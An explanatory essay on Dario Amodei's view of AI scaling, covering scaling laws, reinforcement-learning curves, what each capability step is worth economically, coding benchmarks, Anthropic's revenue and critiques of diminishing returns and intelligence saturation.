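# Dario Amodei and Anthropic on AI scaling and the value of each capability gain

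## Amodei's scaling hypothesis and the shape of the curve

Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude family of AI models. He founded it with colleagues who, like him, had left OpenAI. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that while at OpenAI they were among the first to recognize what is now called the scaling hypothesis, the claim that enlarging models, data and training together will keep producing broader and stronger abilities. The main expense is compute, the calculation used to train or run a model. By his account, capability rises by roughly equal steps for each tenfold increase in training compute, so each step takes about ten times as much compute as the one before. He thinks the steps are still worth the expense because of what each one makes possible. Anthropic sells access to its models and raises money on the expectation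 that they will improve, so he has a commercial interest in being right.

### From speech recognition to a scaling law

Amodei trained as a biophysicist and entered AI in late 2014 by joining the Chinese technology company Baidu, where he worked on speech recognition with the computer scientist Andrew Ng. In November 2024 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman, in *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, that people in the field then thought they still lacked the right algorithms. As a newcomer, he simply gave the network more layers, more data and longer training, and it kept getting better. He did not measure the effect precisely, and at first he thought it might be a quirk of speech recognition. Early results from GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT language model, changed his mind in 2017, because trillions of words of text were available and models were still tiny.

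That year he wrote a document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". He summarized it from memory in February 2026 for another podcaster, Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Amodei argued in the document that clever new methods matter little and about seven things matter a lot: raw compute, the quantity of data, the quality and breadth of the data, the length of training, an objective that can keep rewarding improvement however good the model gets, and two factors related to numerical stability. He had in mind robotics and the game-playing systems of the time, such as AlphaGo, as well as language. He told Fridman that model size, training time and data work like the reagents in a chemical reaction, which stops when any one of them runs out. Under the hypothesis, then, adding chips alone is not enough. The hypothesis is also hard to refute, since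 anyone can blame a stalled model on a shortage of some other ingredient.

Numbers for language arrived in January 2020, when Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, published a set of scaling laws, that is, measured regularities linking a model's performance to its compute, size and data. Amodei, then at OpenAI, is the last of the ten authors, and the paper lists his part as guidance throughout the project. The team trained networks with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) on up to 23 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text. They scored each model by its loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token. When data was plentiful and the model had the best size for its budget, the loss followed a power law in compute:

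L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.050

C₀ is a constant that depends on the vocabulary. The exponent, 0.050, determines how quickly the loss falls as compute increases. Increasing compute tenfold cuts the loss by about 11 percent (10^−0.050 ≈ 0.89), and halving the loss takes about a million times as much compute (2^20). The trend held across eight orders of magnitude, and Kaplan and colleagues wrote that a power law means "diminishing returns with increasing scale".

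The exponent has held up well. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026), a paper on training methods, surveys the literature and reports a value near 0.05 in nearly every study that fitted a pure power law. It also reports that OpenAI used models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute to predict GPT-4's final loss on an internal body of code. OpenAI's formula added a constant, a floor below which the loss cannot go because language is partly unpredictable. This floor makes later improvements smaller in absolute terms. The textbook treatment in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) cautions that slopes differ between experimental regimes, so a scaling law is a local empirical model and should not be treated as a universal theorem.

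### Equal steps for tenfold spending

Loss means little to anyone who wants a program debugged. For a general audience Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, an essay of January 2025, used a different measure. A model that costs $1 million to train might solve 20 percent of important coding tasks, he wrote, a $10 million model 40 percent and a $100 million model 60 percent. He calls the line relating training cost to capability the scaling curve. Its shape here is log-linear, which means equal gains for equal multiplications of compute:

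S = a + b log₁₀(C)

With C in dollars and S in percent, his figures give a = −100 and b = 20. The slope of the curve is b / (C ln 10), so the gain from one more dollar is proportional to 1/C. When spending is ten times as high, the next dollar raises S by a tenth as much.

| Training cost | Tasks solved | Extra spending | Cost of each added percentage point |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 20% | – | – |
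| $10 million | 40% | $9 million | $0.45 million |
| $100 million | 60% | $90 million | $4.5 million |
| $1 billion (by the formula) | 80% | $900 million | $45 million |

These numbers are illustrative, and Amodei qualifies them with "might". Later in the essay he calls scaling-curve figures a crude average that leaves out the differing strengths of particular models. The formula reaches zero at $100,000 and 100 percent at $10 billion, so it cannot hold beyond that range, and a curve of real scores has to bend as it nears either limit.

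The 2020 law also does not imply the 20/40/60 pattern. The law predicts a model's loss, but the model's score depends on how loss relates to success on the task, and that relation can take almost any form. For example, if a job needs twenty correct steps in a row, a model that gets each step right 90 percent of the time finishes the job 12 percent of the time. At 95 percent per step it finishes 36 percent of the time, and at 99 percent, 82 percent. A modest, smooth improvement in per-step accuracy thus produces a large jump in the completion rate. On a different task, the same improvement might change nothing. Kaplan and colleagues wrote in 2020 that researchers still had to investigate whether lower loss meant better performance on relevant language tasks, and that smooth gains in loss might hide what look like qualitative changes in ability.

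### What is exponential and what is not

Amodei often describes a steeper curve than this in public. In June 2026, he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that scaling laws "predict an exponential increase in general cognitive capabilities with increasing computing power". Taken literally, that contradicts the DeepSeek essay. If capability were exponential in compute, each extra dollar would buy more capability than the last, and the third step on his curve would cost far less per point than the first.

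The word does fit the input. Suppose that compute grows tenfold every two years, so that C = C₀ · 10^(t/2) after t years. Put that into the log-linear formula and the result is

S = a + b log₁₀(C₀) + (b/2) t

which is a straight line in time. With his illustrative numbers the score rises by 10 points a year for as long as the spending keeps multiplying. If compute merely grew by a fixed amount each year, progress would slow down. Amodei himself spoke to Fridman of extrapolating "the straight curve". When he explained "the exponential" to Patel, he described models climbing from a smart high-school student to a smart college student to the beginnings of PhD-level and professional work, which sounds like a ladder with evenly spaced rungs.

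Capability can be called exponential only on a scale where each step multiplies something. Elon Musk uses such a scale when he claims that ten times the compute doubles a model's "intelligence", a belief reported by Fortune (2026) and repeated by the bank Morgan Stanley in a research report. Intelligence would then be proportional to C^0.30, where C is compute. Each extra dollar would still buy less than the one before, but intelligence would grow exponentially over time if compute did. Musk's claim needs a unit that gives "twice the intelligence" a definite meaning. The percentage of tasks solved doesn't work, because it can't keep doubling, but the length of job a model can finish might. If each tenfold increase in compute doubled that length, the same models would show an exponential on a chart in hours and a straight line on a chart in doublings.

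### Why the curve might be smooth

Amodei offers what he calls "pure speculation" about why improvement is so regular. He told Fridman that language contains patterns ranging from common to rare. The most common involve individual words, followed by basic grammar, noun-verb agreement, sentence structure and the themes of paragraphs. A small network learns the common patterns, and a larger one also learns rarer ones. If the tail of rare patterns thins out smoothly, as the strength of some kinds of electrical noise does with frequency, performance improves smoothly too.

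The arithmetic behind the guess works. If the k-th most common pattern appears with a frequency proportional to 1/k^(1+α), and a model learns the n most common patterns, the ones it has missed add up to an error proportional to 1/n^α, which is a power law. But this assumes that patterns follow that distribution and that networks learn them in order of frequency. Other explanations start from the network. Yizhou Liu, in *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy*, attributes part of the loss to a language model having to represent many more features than it has dimensions. The features interfere with one another, and the resulting error shrinks in inverse proportion to the network's width.

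None of this yet provides a theory for predicting when the curve will end. Kaplan and colleagues admitted that they had no solid theoretical understanding of their laws and so could not easily tell when to trust them. Amodei likewise told Fridman that "nothing but inductive inference" indicates that the next two years will resemble the last ten. He expects the trend to continue because he has seen it do so despite many predictions that it would end.

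### Diminishing returns and the "wall"

"Diminishing returns" can mean either the falling gain per dollar that the scaling law predicts or a result worse than the law predicts, and the debate about scaling often confuses the two. On the illustrative curve, a $1 billion model that solves 80 percent of the tasks is exactly on trend, although each added point cost a hundred times as much as it did on the way to $10 million. If the same model solved 65 percent, the trend would have broken. Only this second outcome would be evidence against the scaling hypothesis, though the first is a reason not to spend the money if the extra points aren't worth it.

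Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of deep learning, predicted trouble of the second type in a 2022 essay, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. He argued that scaling laws are observations that could stop holding, as Moore's law of ever denser computer chips had begun to slow, and that the measures which had scaled did not capture genuine comprehension. His objection about comprehension would stand even if loss kept falling as predicted, because it concerns whether lower loss brings greater ability. By late 2024 the idea of a wall had spread well beyond Marcus. Willison (2024), summarizing an essay by the researchers Arvind Narayanan, Sayash Kapoor and Benedikt Ströbl, described a new dominant narrative that "model scaling is dead", prompted by the lack of a convincing leap in the two years since GPT-4.

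The most concrete reason to expect the scaling trend to break is a shortage of data, a problem Kaplan and colleagues identified in their original 2020 paper on the scaling law. Their equations contradicted each other at large scale because their recipe put most new compute into bigger models and increased the data too slowly to support the predicted loss. Once data ran short, they estimated, loss would fall with an exponent of about 0.03, so a tenfold increase in compute would cut it by about 7 percent instead of 11. They expected this to happen at around 10,000 petaflop-days of compute, give or take a factor of ten. GPT-3, released the same year, used about a third of that. The estimate depended on their training recipe, and later models used far more compute with a different one. DeepMind's Chinchilla work of 2022 recommended growing data about as fast as model size. *On the Origin of Algorithmic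 Progress in AI* (2025) treats that change as a compute multiplier, an innovation that gives the same capability for less compute.

The stock of human text is still finite, and Amodei conceded to Fridman that running out of data could stop progress, that much of the internet is repetitive or written to please search engines, and that models might stop improving for reasons nobody understands. He would bet against progress stopping. He said models can generate training data themselves, and pointed to AlphaGo Zero, the DeepMind program that went from no skill at the board game Go to above human level by playing against itself. The comparison is weaker for tasks like writing a novel, because no rule determines whether a novel is good in the way the rules of Go determine who won. Amodei accepts some of this. He told Patel that his one bit of fundamental uncertainty, even over long periods, was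 about tasks whose results are hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel, though he already saw substantial generalization to them from verifiable tasks.

When people say AI is hitting a wall, Amodei generally points to past predictions of limits. Critics said that models could master syntax but never meaning, then that they could write a sentence but not a paragraph, then that they could not reason. Each time, he told Fridman, either scaling solved the problem or researchers found a way around it. In the first case the scaling curve held, but in the second it may well have flattened while a new method carried progress forward. Pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text, could therefore be running into limits while AI still advances quickly. Results from late 2024 support at least the claim of rapid progress.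 By Amodei's figures, the best score on SWE-bench, a test built from real software-engineering tasks, rose from 3 or 4 percent to about 50 percent in the ten months before the Fridman interview, just as the belief that progress had stalled was taking hold.

Amodei's later statements are firmer. In January 2026 he wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that behind the swings in public mood there has been "a smooth, unyielding increase in AI's cognitive capabilities", though he added that its continuation "is not certain". The computing specialist Glenn Lockwood objected that this reinterprets scaling laws the way people reinterpreted Moore's law to keep it alive. The objection has some force, because the 2020 law relates compute to a loss, whereas Amodei claims that more compute and more training tasks improve essentially every cognitive skill that Anthropic can measure. He gives no equation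 for this much larger claim.

In March 2026, Amodei told investors at a Morgan Stanley conference that he saw no wall in AI scaling and that Anthropic's annualized revenue was more than $19 billion, according to Heath (2026) in *Anthropic is going to be just fine*. The next month he told the Financial Times, "We don't see anything slowing down", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei declares "there is no end to the rainbow"*.

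### Reinforcement learning as a second curve

Amodei's confidence rests partly on a type of training that the 2020 law did not cover. In reinforcement learning (RL), which follows pretraining, a developer rewards the model for reaching a goal, such as solving a math problem correctly. In the DeepSeek essay, Amodei described RL for step-by-step reasoning as a new curve and said every company was still near the bottom of it. He wrote that spending $1 million on it instead of $0.1 million was enough for "huge gains".

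That position was so attractive because the curve is logarithmic. Increasing spending from $0.1 million to $100 million covers three tenfold steps for less than $100 million, while a developer who has already spent $100 million on pretraining must find another $900 million for a single step. Such cheap gains cannot last, which is why Amodei called the moment a "crossover point". *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that RL for DeepSeek's R1-Zero model used 3.75 percent as much compute as its pretraining, so about one and a half tenfold steps would bring the two level. The paper also notes that RL compute rose more than tenfold between OpenAI's o1 and o3 models, so developers were quickly using up the room for cheap gains.

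By February 2026 Amodei was claiming that the RL curve had the same shape as the pretraining curve. Patel pointed out to him that pretraining had well-known public trends across many orders of magnitude, while RL had no publicly known scaling law. Amodei replied that other companies had published results in which scores on mathematics contests rose log-linearly with the length of RL training, and that Anthropic saw the same "on a wide variety of RL tasks". He gave no Anthropic data that an outsider could check.

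Patel slightly overstated the gap. Four months earlier Khatri and colleagues, most of them working at Meta or at universities, had published a study of RL scaling that took more than 400,000 hours of processor time. Their curve is an S-shape, or sigmoid:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R is the share of held-out problems that the model solves, R₀ is its starting value, and A is its ceiling. C_mid is the training compute needed to reach half of the total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. The middle of the curve is nearly straight when plotted against the logarithm of compute, so a company that measures only that stretch will report log-linear returns, which will hold only until the curve flattens.

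The ceiling depended on the recipe. Computing the network's last layer at higher precision raised it from 0.52 to 0.61, an example of the numerical stability on Amodei's 2017 list. Using a larger model also raised it. Each fitted curve holds the model and the training problems fixed, so the bend does not show that RL as a whole stops producing gains. A developer can add harder problems or start from a better model. The study is only a modest test of prediction, though. In the longest run, the team fitted the curve to the first 50,000 hours and correctly forecast the next 50,000, which is an extrapolation by a factor of two, compared with a factor of ten thousand for the GPT-4 forecast.

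*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives a further reason for caution about such forecasts. It shows mathematically that both a log-linear and a sigmoid curve can approximate RL training over a limited range, which helps explain why different groups report different shapes. Its fitted curves predicted performance later in training more reliably for some mixes of training problems and some test domains than for others.

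Cheng and colleagues also tested whether gains spread to other tasks, which matters more to Amodei's argument. He expects RL to repeat the history of pretraining. He told Patel that GPT-1 learned from a narrow body of fiction and generalized poorly, while GPT-2 learned from a broad sweep of the web and began to generalize; RL has likewise started with contest mathematics and is moving on to code and many other tasks. Cheng and colleagues trained two mid-sized open models, Qwen and Gemma, on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one got better where the other got worse. Training on mathematics alone is the narrow start that Amodei describes, so the result does not refute him, but his case for a general RL curve depends on broader training having a different effect.

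## What a further capability step is worth

A developer deciding whether to pay for another tenfold increase in training compute needs to know what people will do with the better model and what they will pay for it. The scaling curve shows only the capability step, which is the gain in capability from that increase, measured in units such as points on a test. Amodei argues that a step that looks modest in points can make a model much more useful. In the DeepSeek essay, after giving figures of 20, 40 and 60 percent, he wrote that another factor of ten "may correspond to the difference between an undergraduate and PhD skill level". An employer wouldn't set an undergraduate's and a PhD's salaries by their exam marks, because the undergraduate can't do some of the PhD's work.

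### From test points to value

Part of the effect is arithmetic. If a model instantly does a share s of a job and a worker does the rest, the worker gets 1/(1 − s) times as much done in the same time. At the 20, 40, 60 and 80 percent of Amodei's illustrative curve, output is multiplied by 1.25, 1.67, 2.5 and 5, so equal steps on the test bring growing gains in output. Amodei made a similar point to Patel in February 2026, saying that productivity differs greatly between a model that writes 90 percent of the code and one that writes all of it.

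This effect alone can't justify the expense. The extra output rises from 0.25 times a worker's normal output with the $1 million model to 4 times with the $1 billion model, which is less than a threefold gain for each tenfold increase in cost. To justify the expense, better models also have to do valuable things that cheaper ones can't do at all.

To explain why AI companies may come to charge for results, Amodei gave Patel an example of how widely the value of a model's advice can vary. Telling someone to restart a Mac that isn't working might be worth a dollar or a few cents. Telling a pharmaceutical company to move an aromatic ring (a ring-shaped group of atoms) from one end of a drug molecule to the other could be worth tens of millions of dollars. The example is incomplete evidence of what a capability step is worth, because it compares two tasks rather than two models on the same task.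 The drug suggestion counts in favor of a new model only if the old one would have missed it. The suggestion also has to work, and Patel pointed out that most clinical trials fail because the drug doesn't work.

### When the next step pays for itself

The numbers below are illustrative, not Amodei's own. Four models cost $1 million, $10 million, $100 million and $1 billion to train, and the cheapest is worth $5 million to its developer. In one case, each model is worth five times as much as the one before it, and in the other, twelve times as much.

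| Training cost | Value, rising fivefold | Net value | Value, rising twelvefold | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $5 million | $4 million | $5 million | $4 million |
| $10 million | $25 million | $15 million | $60 million | $50 million |
| $100 million | $125 million | $25 million | $720 million | $620 million |
| $1,000 million | $625 million | −$375 million | $8,640 million | $7,640 million |

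The developer should stop at $100 million if value grows fivefold with each step, but go on if it grows twelvefold. Costs and the log-linear returns on the test are the same in both cases, so someone can accept Amodei's whole account of the scaling curve and still reject his conclusion because they disagree about how fast value rises.

If each tenfold increase in training cost C multiplies value by g, value grows in proportion to C^(log₁₀ g). The exponent is 0.70 for fivefold growth and 1.08 for twelvefold. When it is above 1, each extra dollar earns more than the one before, and spending stops only when money, chips or electricity run out. When it is below 1, extra spending eventually stops being profitable, but that may happen only at a very large budget. With eightfold growth, the most profitable of these tenfold budgets would be $10 trillion. Amodei therefore doesn't need value to grow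 faster than cost forever, as long as it rises quickly enough over the next few steps.

### Marginal returns to intelligence

How fast value rises with intelligence depends on what else a task needs. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei gives the example of an air force, which needs both planes and pilots. Hiring more pilots does little once it has run out of planes. He proposes applying the same idea from economics to intelligence by asking about its marginal returns, or how much more gets done when intelligence increases and everything else stays the same. The essay is about what he calls powerful AI, or "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". Such AI would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, work autonomously and run in millions of copies.

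Amodei rejects two extreme views of what better-than-human AI would add. The first is that it would transform the world in seconds or days by improving itself and then solving every remaining problem. He replies that building hardware and running experiments would still take time. The second is that it would add very little, because data and social factors already limit progress. He notes that the economist Tyler Cowen and the writer Matt Yglesias have raised this as a serious concern, but he can think of hundreds of problems where a large group of very smart people would speed up progress considerably.

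Between these extremes, he lists five factors that limit what intelligence can add:

- The outside world has its own speed. Cells and animals grow at a fixed rate, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- Some fields lack data. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them.
- Some systems are so complex or chaotic that even a vastly better predictor could see only slightly further ahead.
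- Humans impose constraints through laws, habits and institutions, including the rules for clinical trials.
- Physical laws set absolute limits, such as the speed of light.

Amodei expects intelligence to find ways around most of these limits over time, though not around physical laws. For instance, researchers might develop experiments on cells that replace slower ones on live animals. A better model could then be worth little at first and much more several years later.

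Biology is his main example of high returns. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, often a tool such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR, drives more than half of all progress in the field. He thinks a shortage of talent holds these discoveries back, since a tiny number of researchers make them, often the same people repeatedly. Many could have come earlier. Scientists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realize they could use it for general gene editing. Many discoveries are also independent, so researchers could pursue them in parallel. He guesses that powerful AI could make them at least ten times as fast, which would fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10. He is very skeptical that a century's progress could fit into one year, because experiments take time and some have to follow others.

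The CRISPR argument benefits from hindsight, since it leaves out the neglected ideas that would have led nowhere. The estimate also covers only powerful AI, at the far end of the scaling curve. A model one step short of that might bring half the benefit or almost none, and the essay doesn't provide a way to tell which.

Amodei expects the ceiling on useful intelligence to differ by field. In the November 2024 interview with Fridman, he guessed that biology has a lot of room above human ability, because each specialist understands only a small part of a system such as the immune system. He guessed that the ceiling may be close to what humans already achieve for materials and for conflicts between people, much as a listener can hear speech only so clearly. He also conceded to Patel that making a chatbot smarter "doesn't really help the average consumer that much". He attributed this to the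 product and denied that it shows models are good enough for the economy as a whole.

A developer can sell one general model to everyone, so it can tolerate some fields where further capability soon stops adding value. Even if a more capable model is worth no more to people who want help with a frozen computer, drug companies and software firms can still pay for its development, provided enough of them need it.

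### Coding as a test case

Amodei's most checkable claims are about software. In the Fridman interview, when the best SWE-bench score was about 50 percent, he said it would probably reach 90 percent in another year (about November 2025), though he added that he didn't know.

The score arrived about five months late. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) put the best result on SWE-bench Verified, the version developers usually report, at 80.9 percent. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview that April, and its *System Card* (2026) for the model describes "a striking leap" on many benchmarks. A reference page, *SWE-bench*, lists the model's Verified score as 93.9 percent, compared with 80.8 percent for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6.

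Some of the jump to 50 percent may come from a change of test. OpenAI published Verified, a set of 500 problems it selected with the help of software engineers, in August 2024 because some tasks in the original test were impossible to complete. The 3 or 4 percent that Amodei gave for the start of 2024 must therefore be a score on an older version.

Verified has faults too. OpenAI audited 138 of its problems that a strong model often failed and found serious defects in 59.4 percent of them, or about 82, which it described as extremely difficult or impossible even for the best model or human. Yet a model that scores 93.9 percent fails only about 30 problems in total, so it must have passed at least 50 of the defective ones. Memorization may explain part of this, since every leading model OpenAI tested could reproduce some of the original fixes or problem descriptions. But it probably doesn't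 explain the whole gain. *SWE-bench* lists scores of 77.8 percent for Mythos Preview and 53.4 percent for Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Pro, a harder version on which OpenAI found much less evidence of memorized answers.

All of this measures capability, while Amodei's claim is about value. He told Patel that coding models were giving a total speed-up of perhaps 15 to 20 percent, up from about 5 percent six months earlier. Over roughly the same six months, the best Verified score rose from 74.9 to 80.9 percent. If his estimates are right, the speed-up tripled or quadrupled while the test score rose six points, as his argument predicts. But his estimates are rough guesses by the head of a company that sells the models, and the software through which programmers use the models was also improving. Patel cited a study in which experienced developers felt more productive with AI but got about 20 percent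 less done. Amodei replied that the benefit within Anthropic was unambiguous and that commercial pressure left no time for pretending.

Revenue is a more direct measure of what customers think a model is worth. Amodei told Patel that Anthropic's revenue grew from zero to $100 million in 2023, to $1 billion in 2024, and to $9–10 billion in 2025. These appear to be annualized rates, which project recent sales over a full year. If sales grew at a steady rate, actual sales during 2025 would have been a little under $4 billion. *We must pay Google the difference* (Dina, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that 2025 revenue was twelve times 2024 revenue. The same report gives a loss of $42 billion for 2025, of which $34 billion was an accounting charge.

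Some of Anthropic's revenue growth would have come without a more capable model. Amodei estimates that the industry's compute grows about threefold a year, so a tenfold increase takes about two years. Anthropic's revenue rose about a hundredfold in two years, far more than even the twelvefold case requires. But the company started from almost nothing, and much of the increase came from new customers and new products such as its programming tool Claude Code.

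Revenue also depends on competitors. Patel argued to Amodei that the quality of the best alternative limits a developer's profit margin, so a company can lose income when a rival catches up, even if its own model is as useful as before. Accounting choices affect reported revenue too. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026) warns that Anthropic reports revenue gross, before deducting partners' shares, which inflates its headline figures relative to companies that report net. But revenue understates value, because customers generally buy a model only when it is worth more to them than its price. Amodei expects this surplus to be enormous if AI cures diseases, and he leaves open how AI companies and drug makers would split the rest of the value.

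### The scaling paradox

Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, describes how slowly accuracy improves with compute. Ord defines accuracy as the reciprocal of the loss in the 2020 scaling law. Accuracy then grows as the 1/20 power of compute, so the compute required grows as the 20th power of the accuracy desired. Computer scientists often call a problem tractable when the resources it needs grow as a fixed power of its size, but Ord points out that those powers rarely exceed 3. GPT-3 used about 70 times as much compute as GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times as much as GPT-3. In most other areas of life, he writes, people would take such a requirement as proof that an approach was failing to scale.

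By Ord's measure, one capability step in the worked example raises accuracy by 12 percent (10^0.05 ≈ 1.12). For value to keep up with cost, a model that is 12 percent more accurate has to be worth ten times as much. This is less implausible than it sounds, because customers don't pay for the reciprocal of a loss, and a different measure of accuracy would give a different percentage for the same two models. Gwern's *Complexity no Bar to AI* argues more broadly that arguments from diminishing returns to computing ignore nonlinear returns to small advantages in intelligence. A drug that works, for example, is worth far more than a very similar molecule that almost works.

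Ord himself offers the best reply, which is that financial returns might scale very well with resources even though accuracy scales badly. If returns rose faster than spending, as in the twelvefold case in the table, each extra dollar would earn more than the last, which would explain why a few companies are each investing as much as they can. Their heavy investment shows only that they expect such returns, and they could be wrong. Ord's essay leaves Amodei's conclusion open but weakens one argument for it, because Ord reads the smoothness of the scaling laws as evidence of "poor but predictable scaling".

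### Intelligence saturation

Other critics doubt that value can keep rising. The economics blog Noahpinion quotes a conjecture that intelligence has an upper bound, so that increasing it is like "making the ball rounder". In the Brookings Institution working paper *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, Kording and Marinescu (2025) argue that the limit comes from the physical world. They say production needs both physical work, which changes things, and intelligence, which makes that work efficient. Better teaching materials still need a teacher and a classroom, and a smarter controller can speed up a car factory only until the machines reach their mechanical limits.

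Their model divides the economy into a physical sector with output P and an intelligence sector with output I:

Y = [τP^ρ + (1 − τ)I^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is total output, τ is the weight of the physical sector, and ρ sets how easily one sector can replace the other. When ρ is negative, the two are complements, and Y approaches a ceiling of τ^(1/ρ) · P however large I becomes. For example, with τ = 0.5, ρ = −1 and P = 1, increasing I from 1 to 10 raises output from 1 to 1.82. Increasing it from 10 to 100 raises output only to 1.98, and more intelligence can never raise it past 2. A tenfold increase in compute might raise output even less, because the model also allows for diminishing returns when AI produces I.

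Kording and Marinescu cite evidence that research productivity has fallen by 8 to 10 percent a year, even as the number of researchers has grown. They also cite evidence that information technology added at most one percentage point to annual economic growth at its peak in the 1990s and 2000s, and US surveys from August and November 2024 in which generative AI saved about 1.4 percent of working time across all workers.

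The surveys are weak evidence about later models, and the small number could reflect slow adoption rather than saturation. The decline in research productivity is harder for Amodei to explain, because he expects discoveries in biology to come ten times as fast with many more talented researchers. He could answer that few of the added researchers had the rare talent he has in mind, but we can't tell from the overall figures whether that is true.

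Even if saturation is real, it may be a long way off. With τ at 0.1 instead of 0.5, the first tenfold increase in I raises output to 5.3 times its starting level and the second raises it to 9.2 times, with a ceiling of 10 times that level. If ρ is positive, there is no ceiling. Kording and Marinescu accept that technology could push the economy in that direction by turning physical tasks into virtual ones. Amodei relies on a similar shift when he suggests that simulations could replace some biological experiments. He also shares part of their reasoning. In a footnote to *Machines of Loving Grace*, he cites "decreasing marginal returns to intelligence" as the reason AI that builds better AI will have less effect than people might imagine.

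A developer can also profit from a better model while total output barely grows. Kording and Marinescu note that 60 percent of workers could work remotely at the height of the COVID-19 pandemic, which suggests that much of today's work needs no physical presence. A model that does some of that work more cheaply can earn its developer a great deal.

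## Why cheaper training leads to more spending

Amodei argues in the DeepSeek essay that developers spend more on training even as the cost of training a model of a given quality falls. He wrote that innovations shift the whole scaling curve, and he measures each shift as a compute multiplier. With a 2x multiplier, a company can train the model that solves 40 percent of coding tasks for $5 million instead of $10 million, and the 60 percent model for $50 million instead of $100 million. Leading companies often find small multipliers of about 1.2x, sometimes medium ones of about 2x, and once in a while very large ones of about 10x. These multipliers come from changes to a model's architecture, software that makes better use of the chips, and new generations of chips.

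A company can also keep its budget and get a better model. With a multiplier m, the formula for his illustrative curve becomes

S = a + b log₁₀(mC)

so the score at a given budget rises by b log₁₀(m). With b = 20, a 1.2x multiplier adds 1.6 points and a 2x multiplier adds 6. A 10x multiplier adds 20 points, the same as a capability step. On paper, thirteen small multipliers of 1.2x add up to slightly more than one 10x multiplier, but in practice improvements overlap. In experiments for *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, researchers combined several well-known improvements and measured a total gain of 7.9x, when multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7x.

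### How fast the cost falls

Amodei's first yearly rate, 1.68x, comes from work by his team at OpenAI. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) counted the arithmetic operations needed to train an image classifier to the accuracy of AlexNet, an influential network from 2012. By 2019 the most efficient network needed 44 times fewer, so efficiency had doubled about every 16 months, or grown 1.68x a year. This count leaves out cheaper chips and better use of them, which can matter a lot. Hernandez and Brown mention a contest in which the cost of training another image classifier fell from $2,323 to $12.60 in less than a year.

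In January 2025 Amodei guessed that the rate was "maybe ~4x/year". He said the older figure ignored hardware and efficiency, so the new one presumably includes them. He gave no calculation, but his guess was close to standard estimates. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives about 3x a year for algorithms and 1.3x for hardware prices, or 3.9x combined.

Several later estimates are higher, partly because they measure different things. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares models' capabilities with their training compute and release dates, and its highest estimate covers only the models with the best algorithms of their time. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) tracks the models that reached each level of capability with the least compute. Anson Ho's February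 2026 estimate, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, covers all training, including the stages after pretraining. *The Price of Progress* (2025) measures the cost of running a model that achieves a given benchmark score.

| Estimate | Improvement per year | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | 1.68x | Operations to train an image classifier, 2012–2019 |
| Amodei's guess, January 2025 | about 4x | Algorithms, efficiency and hardware |
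| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | about 9x (range 3x–40x) | Training compute, models with the best algorithms |
| MIRI | 16x–60x | Training compute, 2023–2025 |
| Epoch AI | about 10x (80% interval 2x–50x) | All training compute |
| *The Price of Progress* | 5x–10x | Price of running a model |

These numbers are all uncertain. Developers rarely publish their training compute, and Ho writes that his own best guess might change from day to day. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* rejects the exponential trends that Amodei and Epoch AI describe. It discusses nanochat, a program that trains a model as good as GPT-2 for one six-hundredth of the cost. That means the cost fell by about 2.5x a year over the roughly seven years since GPT-2, including gains from hardware, which is well short of 4x.

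### When savings go back into training

Amodei says that when costs fall, companies put the savings into smarter models "for the same huge cost we were originally planning to spend", which would leave spending unchanged. He also says that they "spend more, not less". He attributes both to the high value of a more intelligent model.

High value alone isn't enough, as a simple model shows. Let V(n) be the value of a model n capability steps above some starting model, and let K be the cost of training the starting model. Each step multiplies the cost by ten, so training costs C = K · 10ⁿ. The company's gain, V(n) − C, is greatest where a little more capability adds as much to value as to cost:

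V′(n) = C ln 10, so C = V′(n) / ln 10

V′(n) is the marginal value of capability, in dollars per step, and ln 10 is about 2.3. If every step is worth $230 million, for example, the best budget is $100 million however cheap training becomes. A compute multiplier lowers K, so the company trains a better model and n rises. The company should spend more if successive steps are worth more, the same if they are worth equal amounts, and less if they are worth less.

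The table shows how a 2x multiplier changes a best budget of $100 million.

| Value of each step relative to the last | New best budget | Improvement in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Five times | $500 million | 1 step |
| Equal | $100 million | 0.30 of a step |
| Half | $85 million | 0.23 of a step |

Amodei's first version, in which companies reinvest all the savings and their budgets stay the same, requires only that each step be worth as much as the last, while his second requires each step to be worth more. If the value grows more than tenfold with each step, as in the earlier twelvefold example, a company is already spending all it can raise, so cheaper training raises spending only if it leads investors to provide more money.

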